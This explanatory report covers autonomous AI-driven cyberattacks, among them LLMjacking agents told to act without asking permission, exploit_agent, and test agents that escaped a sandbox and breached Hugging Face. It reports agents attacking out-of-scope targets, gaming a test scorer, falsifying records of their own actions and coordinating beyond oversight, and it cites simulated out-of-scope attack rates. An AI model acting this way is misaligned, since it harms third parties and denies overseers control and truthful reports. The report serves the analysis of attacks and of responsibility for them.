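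Malware can therefore run with no human in the loop and still be automated rather than autonomous. LameHug is better described as automated malware with AI-written commands. PROMPTSPY has an autonomous component, but the attack as a whole would be hybrid because people take over the phone afterwards. The NYU prototype comes closest to a fully autonomous attack, at least from launch to ransom note, but its phases were fixed, so the model had less to decide than the paper's phrase "full autonomy" suggests.

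Malware can leave more decisions to the model without much new code. If LameHug's prompt had asked the model to find whatever would interest a foreign intelligence service, and the program had sent the results of each command back to the model, the model would have had far more to decide. Two agents found in 2026, exploit_agent and one that Symantec captured, went further and were built to run without an operator.

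When the prompts are in the program, investigators can check how narrow the model's choice was. Google and ESET were able to publish the human-written instructions for LameHug and PROMPTSPY, whereas Anthropic has not published GTG-1002's prompts. The model's replies are harder to recover because they differ from run to run and may never reach the victim's disk. If attackers keep the prompts on their own server and send them only when needed, a captured sample will not show what they asked the model to do.

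## Attack software found in 2026 that was built to run without an operator

In September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group published *From Prompting to Autonomy*, its quarterly report on how attackers use AI. The group wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild", according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. A pipeline here is a chain of attack steps in which each step feeds the next. The security company Symantec then described an agent whose instructions let it take up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone. Ten weeks after its September report, Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of software flaws with no human in the loop.

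Malware that queries a model while it runs usually uses the model for a narrow task. The developers of these newer systems intended the model to do much more, and in one case to choose the victims. It is harder to establish whether the systems ever worked that way in a real attack.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

The September report also describes an attack with real victims. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated a break-in at an organisation's cloud infrastructure. The attacker, probably after money, used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instruction files to set up several agents there. In less than six hours, the attacker and the agents planned, built and ran a campaign that compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

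Google wrote that the agents managed scanning for flaws, handled errors and switched between internet addresses "without manual intervention". The traffic came from the first victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate.

News reports differ on when the six hours began. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* opens by saying that the attackers used agents to compromise the cloud resource too. In SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker broke in first and then assembled the agents, and NDTV also counts the six hours from after the break-in. The second version is more likely because ITPro's fuller description later in the article agrees with it. If so, the initial break-in should not be attributed to the agents.

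The campaign was therefore a hybrid attack, and probably an AI-orchestrated one. A person set the goal and supplied the instructions, and the agents did much of the rest. But Google applied the phrase "without manual intervention" only to scanning, troubleshooting and changing addresses, so the attacker may still have decided, for instance, which credentials to keep.

Google called this framework autonomous but said in the same report that it had not seen a fully autonomous pipeline. Both statements can be true if the first refers to particular tasks and the second to a whole attack. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* likewise noted that human attackers remained involved and that many of the techniques in the report were still being tested.

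John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told reporters that criminals would gravitate to attacks "faster than we can respond to". Six hours leaves defenders little time, whether or not a human made the decisions.

### From software update to exploit

On 16 November, Google published its next report, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, which describes exploit_agent, a framework of several AI agents. Google found it on a staging server (a machine where attackers prepare tools and keep data) that the operator had left exposed to the internet.

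exploit_agent works from the updates that software makers publish. An update that repairs a flaw also gives away where the flaw was. Suppose the software behind the dental wholesaler's website gets an update that adds a check on who may upload files. The new lines suggest that the old version lets anybody upload them, and the wholesaler remains exposed until it installs the update. Security specialists call a flaw like this an n-day, while a zero-day is one that attackers exploit before a fix exists.

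According to passages NDTV quotes, the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. It does this continuously, using both leading commercial-grade models and locally hosted ones. The release of a patch could set off an attack without anyone ordering it.

Part of this is ordinary automation, since comparing two versions of a program takes no judgment and the order of the stages seems to be fixed. The models make their choices when working out which change fixed a vulnerability and when writing code to exploit it. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that models do well at this because an attacker can point them at a limited set of material, such as code versions, release notes and published research, whereas hunting for a zero-day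 requires a much broader analysis. exploit_agent resembles the NYU ransomware prototype, whose models also made their choices within stages that people had laid down.

It is less clear what exploit_agent does when an exploit fails. Open-source attack frameworks such as ARTEX and CAIRN adjust their tactics to the results of earlier attempts, according to Hindustan Times. If exploit_agent does the same, it makes decisions that a program trying each exploit once before moving on to the next website would not.

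Attack software that writes and runs exploits without help probably fails often. Patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, came out on 21 October. Hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work then appeared, and Google thinks language models probably wrote them.

### Google's claim and the headlines

Google said it had, for the first time, identified attackers using language models to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". Several news outlets reported this as a bigger claim. TechRadar's headline was *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, and Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* also refers to the "first fully autonomous AI-powered cyberattack".

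Discovering and exploiting a flaw gives an attacker initial access. In the attack on the wholesaler, the group still had to obtain administrator rights, find the customer records and copy them, and Google's sentence doesn't cover those steps. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) stays closer to Google's claim in its opening sentence, which mentions only the discovery and exploitation of flaws, but its headline leaves out that limit. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* does the same.

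NDTV points out that exploit_agent worked on flaws that software makers had already found and fixed, so "discovery" here does not necessarily mean finding unknown weaknesses.

"First" means the first that Google had seen. Google found the server in the quarter before the November report, but the operator could have been running the framework for longer. The change between Google's two reports is therefore weak evidence that attackers began using such frameworks between September and November.

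Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* covers the same report under nearly the opposite headline. It says Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, and quotes Google's view that operations will continue to move along a scale, "approaching fully agentic intrusions". This forecast is about sophisticated attacks, and exploit_agent could be a crude early example, which removes some of the contradiction. But if attackers are still approaching fully agentic intrusions, Google can hardly have meant that exploit_agent had already carried one out from start to finish.

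Google is partly to blame for the confusion because it titled its short public summary *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* and used it to promote Google AI Threat Defense, a set of security products. NDTV reported this commercial interest and added, fairly, that it doesn't invalidate the research. But it is a good reason to rely on the report's narrower sentence instead of the summary's title.

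### Evidence from the server

Google found more than the framework itself, and each find supports a different part of the account.

| What Google found | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent, connected to several models | Somebody built software to exploit patched flaws without human approval | How often it ran and how often it got in |
| Data stolen from victims | Somebody broke into real organisations | Whether the framework's own exploits yielded the data |
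| Scripts for use after a break-in | The operator had prepared for the later stages | Whether a person or an agent ran them |
| Data on the victims (telemetry) | An interest in French media, entertainment and education websites | How many victims there were, and who or what chose them |
| A comment in Russian in the configuration file | A person was meant to set up part of the system by hand | Who that person was |

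The stolen data makes this more than a laboratory project, but, as NDTV notes, Google doesn't explicitly establish that an exploit written by the framework led to any of the thefts. The operator could have broken in with other tools, or before the framework was finished, and kept everything on the same machine. The scripts could search a victim's internal network, guess passwords and install webshells, which are small programs for controlling a web server remotely. If a person started the scripts one at a time, the later part of each attack was ordinary hacking.

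Google may know more than it has published. An investigator with the whole server could compare the time of an exploit with the dates of the stolen files. Google hasn't named the victims or said how many there were, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

The French targets are harder to interpret. Google attributes the pattern to the operator's interests, and the most likely explanation is that somebody gave the framework a list of websites or a type of site to look for. But a similar pattern would appear if the framework attacked whatever ran a certain application and that application was popular with French publishers and schools. In that case, a person would have chosen the method of attack rather than the targets. Either explanation is compatible with a fully autonomous attack, provided that the person made the choice before launch.

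The Russian comment, an instruction to enter the models' access keys personally, "here, not in the chat", reads more like a setup note for a person than a prompt for the AI. An AI coding assistant may even have written it, since the warning about the chat would make sense from a chatbot helping someone build the system. *Żywy haker już niepotrzebny. Google ujawnia nowy rodzaj cyberataku AI*, a Polish news report from naTemat, treats the line as the prompt that a human gave to the AI, after which everything ran automatically. The report also suggests at the start that the agents probably came from Russia, although it later acknowledges that Google doesn't identify the culprits from the comment. CyberScoop describes the operator as Russian-speaking, which is a weaker claim because plenty of people outside Russia speak the language.

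Outside commentators have mostly discussed defence. Sally Vincent, a threat researcher at the security company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that monitoring for unfamiliar tools, unusual access to data and changes in the volume of activity could expose such attacks even when the attacker uses valid credentials. Google also says the current frameworks are noisy and leave recognisable traces. Neither point shows how much exploit_agent did by itself, and no outside researcher appears to have published an examination of the server.

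### The agent that Symantec captured

Symantec's evidence came from a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a vulnerable system to study attackers. This one posed as an AI service that anyone on the internet could use without a password. In the summer of 2026, someone sent it the complete instructions for an attack agent, apparently believing a real model would carry them out. Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar published their findings on 21 October.

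The agent relies on *LLMjacking*, the use of somebody else's AI model without permission. The model's owner pays for the computing, and the attackers have no account that a provider could ban. They had used stolen computing power this way before. In *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), published in June, Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig described attackers using it to build offensive agents.

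According to the researchers, the new agent was distinctive because the hijacked model "plans and drives the attack". Its instructions were to scan for new targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. They came with descriptions of about 74 tools. In a setting that the operators called "Skynet" mode, after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, the model was to use the tools without asking permission and to keep going, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

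Arab48's *قراصنة يستهدفون نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي لتحويلها إلى أدوات للهجمات الإلكترونية* (2026) makes clear that 100,000 steps is a limit the operators set, and that nobody has shown the agent took that many. The limit is almost nineteen times the number of AI-executed commands recovered from the Mexican intrusions, but the decoy never executed the agent's tools, so there is no record of the agent attacking anybody.

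A day later, a second request reached the decoy from a different address. It asked the model to decode a finished script for installing mining software, apparently written for camera servers. Symantec recorded the script without running it. People or software had prepared the script beforehand, so the model would not have affected what the script did.

Some coverage gave the impression of a successful campaign. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says in its summary that the agent "deployed cryptominers, stole credentials, and recruited new AI systems autonomously". The article later notes that Symantec doesn't say how many victims the agent compromised. In contrast, iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, citing The Register, reports that the researchers had no evidence that the tool had been used in real large-scale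 attacks, though they considered it ready to use.

The decoy also logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for open AI services or trying stolen keys, so these totals provide little information about the agent.

Another company's decoys lend Symantec's account some support. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers were hijacking exposed AI services to run agents against live targets belonging to third parties. Between March and May, Zenity's sensors detected three operators doing this, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026). One of them sent a message of 140,000 characters that loaded an attack framework called Strix and pointed it at a working French auction site, with orders not to ask for permission. (Nothing published connects this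 operator with exploit_agent.)

Zenity's case makes it more plausible that Symantec had found a working method rather than a joke. The operator in Zenity's case named the victim and left the attack to the agent, while the operators in Symantec's case wanted the agent to find its own victims.

### Autonomy by design and autonomy in operation

A system is *autonomous by design* if its builders gave it the tools and permission to act without a person. An investigator can often establish this from the program, its prompts and its settings. A system is *autonomous in operation* if it chose and carried out the steps of an attack while nobody directed or approved them. To establish this, an investigator needs a record of a run and evidence of what people did during it.

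An attack can easily be less autonomous than its software was designed to be. Suppose the group attacking the wholesaler allows its agent 100,000 steps and leaves it unattended overnight. After forty steps the agent gets stuck on a login page. In the morning a member of the group reads the log, types in a password bought from another criminal and restarts the agent. The attack was a hybrid, although the design allowed for a fully autonomous one. Someone who read only the agent's instructions could not tell whether it had needed this help.

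The agent Symantec described would face particular difficulties because it has to use whatever unprotected model it finds. A capable commercial model might be able to plan a long attack but refuse to take part, which is why the operators included instructions meant to override its safeguards. A small model on a hobbyist's server might agree to everything but lose track after a dozen steps. Arab48 likewise notes that success would depend on how the model responded and what its tools could reach.

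An attack can also be well documented without much evidence that the software acted autonomously. In September 2026 the security company GreyNoise reported that an attacker had used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The campaign compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries, and took credentials from 280 of the victims. The attacker went from an empty workspace to control of a first victim's server in just under four hours. Once the wider campaign began, it compromised at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds. A person could not have approved each of those 11 break-ins separately, but could have chosen the list of targets, tested the exploit on the first victim and given a single order to attack the rest.

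The same uncertainty applies to the ready-made frameworks in Google's November report. CAIRN's agents work in a loop of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, a design that gives them a good deal of freedom. Google saw it used in intrusions against targets that included the American aerospace industry. Another attacker used a customised version of PentAGI, a similar framework, to scan organisations in Asia between late August and early October. These cases confirm use against real targets but not the degree of autonomy, because a person can stop such a framework after every step or let it run unattended.

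At the other extreme, Google's September report mentions a Chinese-linked espionage group that used Gemini to design a framework for observing a target, reasoning about it and acting. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets while it was still trying to build the framework. The design might be as autonomous as that of Symantec's agent, and a count of "autonomous attack systems" based on design would have to include it.

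The agent's design still matters to defenders, who don't need to wait for a confirmed victim before protecting themselves. Symantec also argues that combining familiar techniques in one self-directed agent lowers the skill needed for a broad campaign, because an operator "can hand the model a goal and let it work". That is a reasonable reading of the agent's purpose, but the decoy couldn't show how well the agent would have worked.

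### The two systems on the five roles

The table describes the designs and gives the evidence from real attacks in its last row.

| Role | exploit_agent | Symantec's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | People | People |
| Choosing targets | Framework chooses flaws from new patches; unclear who or what chooses the websites | Agent, by scanning the internet |
| Planning the next step | Stages apparently fixed; models work out the flaw and the exploit | Model |
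| Executing it | Framework for the break-in; unclear afterwards | The tool's own modules, directed by the model |
| Checking results and deciding whether to go on | Unclear | Model, for up to 100,000 steps |
| Evidence from real attacks | Google reports use by attackers and found stolen data, but no published link between the data and the exploits | None; the decoy did not execute the tools |

The agent Symantec described takes over more of the human roles, including the choice of targets. That choice may involve less judgment than it seems to. If the agent attacks every server on which its scan finds a known weakness, it selects victims much as the Slammer worm did, but more efficiently. If it compares what it finds and attacks the most valuable systems first, the model is making a decision that people made in the GTG-1002 campaign.

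Symantec's agent has no attack to classify, so we can say only that its builders designed it for fully autonomous attacks. The label for exploit_agent depends on what happened after the break-in. If the operator took over and ran the scripts by hand, the attacks were hybrid, with a first stage that needed no human. If the framework also ran the scripts and copied the data without further orders, the attacks were fully autonomous.

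## The Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on its own models when hundreds of the test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody ordered the attack. There is a detailed record of it, whereas Symantec had an attack agent's instructions but no record of an attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company could not identify the model or the operator. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible only on 20 July, after an alert about its systems, according to its technical report of August 2026. The agents had lost their access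 to Hugging Face a week earlier.

That delay is good evidence that nobody at OpenAI was directing the attack. Hugging Face's description turned out to be largely right, but on 16 July it was partly a guess, because Hugging Face couldn't rule out from its logs that a person was giving orders from elsewhere.

### What people decided

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. People at OpenAI chose the test, the models and how long each agent could work. They also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability.

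The instructions clearly limited each agent to the specified flaw, and an agent would fail if it got the flag another way, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves came from this group. Nobody had intended to set impossible tasks. An agent that was given one and had several days to work on it had time to look for another way to pass.

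OpenAI also had warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing something similar, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests, made repairs and resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

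### What the agents decided

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a closed test environment, each meant to work alone. From 8 July, agents got out of it and reached the internet. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

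Only a small minority of all the test agents took part in the attack, but a large majority of those that knew about it did. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

Some agents organised the others by handing out assignments, dividing the work into "lanes" and inviting objections to risky plans. One agent asked for permission to email a researcher about access to a dataset, and another vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). A different agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to its plan, received none and went ahead. An investigator who found only the words "approved" and "veto" in a log might mistake the agents' supervision of each other for human supervision.

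Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets apparently related to the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of that work, which refers to "the agent" as if there had been only one. The figure of 700 comes from OpenAI's records.

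At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended them. It is unlikely that a person stopped them to end the attack, because OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until eight days later.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Hugging Face believes that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI likewise writes that they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR investigated and concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

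The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, so they had less need for stolen answers. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for material on Hugging Face that would show them how to fool it. Much of their effort went into evading a check that OpenAI hadn't included in its version of the test. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

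Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent and the solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. With either motive, the agents were trying to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

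Transcripts that METR later read make it hard to believe Fortune's suggestion in July that the models may not have regarded what they did as cheating. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) calls the attack accidental, which describes OpenAI's part better than the agents' part. OpenAI didn't mean to attack anyone, but many agents continued after noting that they were outside their task.

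### What outside investigators could see

These details are public because OpenAI let outsiders read its records. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, the METR and Redwood researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning and actions. They also had what they estimated was a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board, and they spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. Hugging Face had its own server logs and recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

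OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The researchers couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

They also had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and describing an agent's deception too kindly. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, though the cases found were small experiments. These problems affect details such as the percentages for motive much more than the main finding that agents chose to attack Hugging Face.

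According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and examine whether the agents would have done something worse.

### Autonomy of means and autonomy of scope

Classifying this case requires a distinction that hardly mattered for the earlier attacks. *Autonomy of means* is the freedom to choose how to reach a goal within limits people have set. *Autonomy of scope* is the system's own decision to go beyond those limits, for example by attacking a target its operators had ruled out.

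In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude had considerable autonomy of means, but people chose every organisation it attacked. Symantec's agent was supposed to find its own victims, but doing so would not have shown autonomy of scope, because its operators had told it to. The Hugging Face agents did show autonomy of scope, because they chose a target when nobody had given them that choice.

An AI system shows autonomy of scope only when it exceeds a limit someone has set, and criminals rarely write their limits down. If the group's agent enters the delivery company's system, that counts as autonomy of scope if the group had limited it to the wholesaler, but not if the group had told it to steal whatever it could. An investigator couldn't distinguish the two cases without the instructions. Tests have written instructions, so they are likely to provide the clearest evidence of autonomy of scope.

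Going outside the intended limits isn't enough either. If someone enters the wrong internet address when setting up a test, an agent may treat a real company as part of the exercise and attack it. The agent didn't decide to exceed its limits in that case, because the limits themselves were wrong.

### Whether people directed the attack

The intrusion can reasonably be called a human-directed operation, because OpenAI's staff told the agents to break into software and the agents attacked Hugging Face to succeed at that test. People had also shaped the agents' behaviour through training. OpenAI found that the main model had sometimes been rewarded for getting round a task's limits, and that its probing of forbidden systems increased during one training run. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, switching to the scaffold that customers get, including its software and instructions,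 could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100.

The counterargument is that OpenAI caused the attack but didn't direct it. Nobody at OpenAI named Hugging Face as a target or planned or approved any step, and the instructions ruled out what the agents did. OpenAI didn't want the result, either. A criminal group that leaves its agent running overnight wants it to steal records, whereas OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill, and cheating would have spoiled the measurement.

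For classification, the case against is stronger, because people directed a test and the agents turned part of it into an attack. The table shows where this happened.

| Role | The test as OpenAI set it | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | People: use a given flaw to get the flag | Agents: find material that would help them pass the test |
| Choosing targets | People | Agents |
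| Planning the next step | Agents | Agents, some of them directing others |
| Executing it | Agents | Agents |
| Checking results and deciding whether to go on | Agents, then an automatic scorer | Agents, until Hugging Face shut them out |

The last three roles barely differ between the columns because OpenAI had always meant the agents to fill them. The first two passed from people to the agents. The attack was therefore fully autonomous. No person is known to have made or approved a decision in it between the launch of the test and the theft of the data. OpenAI did launch more test agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined the attack, but the people who launched them thought they were running a test.

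### Other tests that went out of bounds

Test agents also broke into real organisations other than Hugging Face in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Models from Meta and Google also breached real organisations during misconfigured tests. Whether these cases involved autonomy of scope depends on whether the models believed the systems were part of the test. A model that believed this chose its means, but human mistakes set the scope.

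A simulation can remove that uncertainty about the set-up, because its designers know which targets they have ruled out. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from simulated tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

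No real company was harmed. The rates apply only to AISI's set-up, but they show how often a model went outside its permitted limits under known conditions. The Hugging Face case can't provide such a rate because the agents there recruited one another.

### Who is responsible

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety and rejected "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok".

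California makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is unfair competition, which alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has ruled on either claim.

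AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That number comes from OpenAI's report to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so it isn't a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had earlier described the incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

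OpenAI may be right that nobody directed the attack between 8 and 13 July and still be responsible for it. Whether it should have prevented the attack depends mostly on the weeks before, when people chose the safeguards, read the alerts and decided to resume testing. Happe and colleagues' view that people remain responsible for the foreseeable actions of the agents they use fits this case well. If autonomy excused whoever starts an agent, the gang attacking the wholesaler could reduce its responsibility by removing the two points at which its agent stops for approval.

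OpenAI's best defence is that it took precautions and the agents got past them through previously unknown flaws. Developers also need to test dangerous abilities before they release a model. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society. Pusateri's point about other labs helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because a lab should expect a problem that every lab has. But Anthropic disclosed its cases only after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's internal alerts are better evidence of what the company could have foreseen.

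Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that went out of control, which led to its author's conviction. But Robert Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI told its agents to attack test software. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A prosecutor would have to show that a person had the necessary intent, and the transcripts show it only in the agents.

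## Tests of how far models get without help

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that went out of bounds. When a test stays within bounds, researchers know what people contributed, because they decided it beforehand, and they can record every action the model takes. Investigators of real attacks rarely have this information. Researchers can also repeat the same attack from the same starting point and count how often it fails.

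Testers usually rule out human help after the start and then measure how far the model gets. Investigators of an incident, by contrast, know roughly what the attack achieved and have to work out how much people helped.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's test The Last Ones is a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks. It has four subnets, or separate sections, and about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model must copy sensitive data out of a protected database. AISI divides this task into 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. They include stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

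The model starts with access to the network, as if the wholesaler's bookkeeper had already typed her password into the fake page. AISI also supplies a simple scaffold, standard hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A run using all 100 million cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end.

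AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had earlier reported two of ten for GPT-5.5.

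The difference between three and six successes in ten attempts doesn't mean much. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the true success rate overlap, at about 11 to 60 per cent for three successes and about 31 to 83 per cent for six. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems, in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence that it had improved, because no model had completed that range before.

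The number of steps a model completes measures its ability, not its autonomy. A run that gets stuck at step 22 is just as autonomous as one that reaches step 32, since nobody helped in either case. A score of 22 out of 32 therefore does not mean that the run was "69 per cent autonomous".

AISI describes another of its measures as a measure of autonomy. It estimates how long a human expert would take to do the longest tasks that a model can complete reliably. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to show its limit. The measure indicates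 how big a job an operator could leave to the model, which would matter to a criminal group that wants to run attacks overnight without supervision.

AISI's simple scaffold and limited budget probably made the models look less capable than they are. The results could also overstate their ability, because the network was vulnerable and undefended, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to check how a model reached the goal before they count a success.

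### Tests with stronger defences

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal. AISI asked the models, without giving hints, to obtain a stored form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research systems.

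AISI spent five months building its hardened cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

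Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The behaviour is strong evidence of autonomy because nobody had given the models a route to follow.

AISI had meant the models to work their way in from the edge of the network, but an error in the router's settings gave them access to internal systems from the start. They still had no login details. Engadget wrote that the model "broke in on the first try", which is not quite accurate because the model didn't start outside the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

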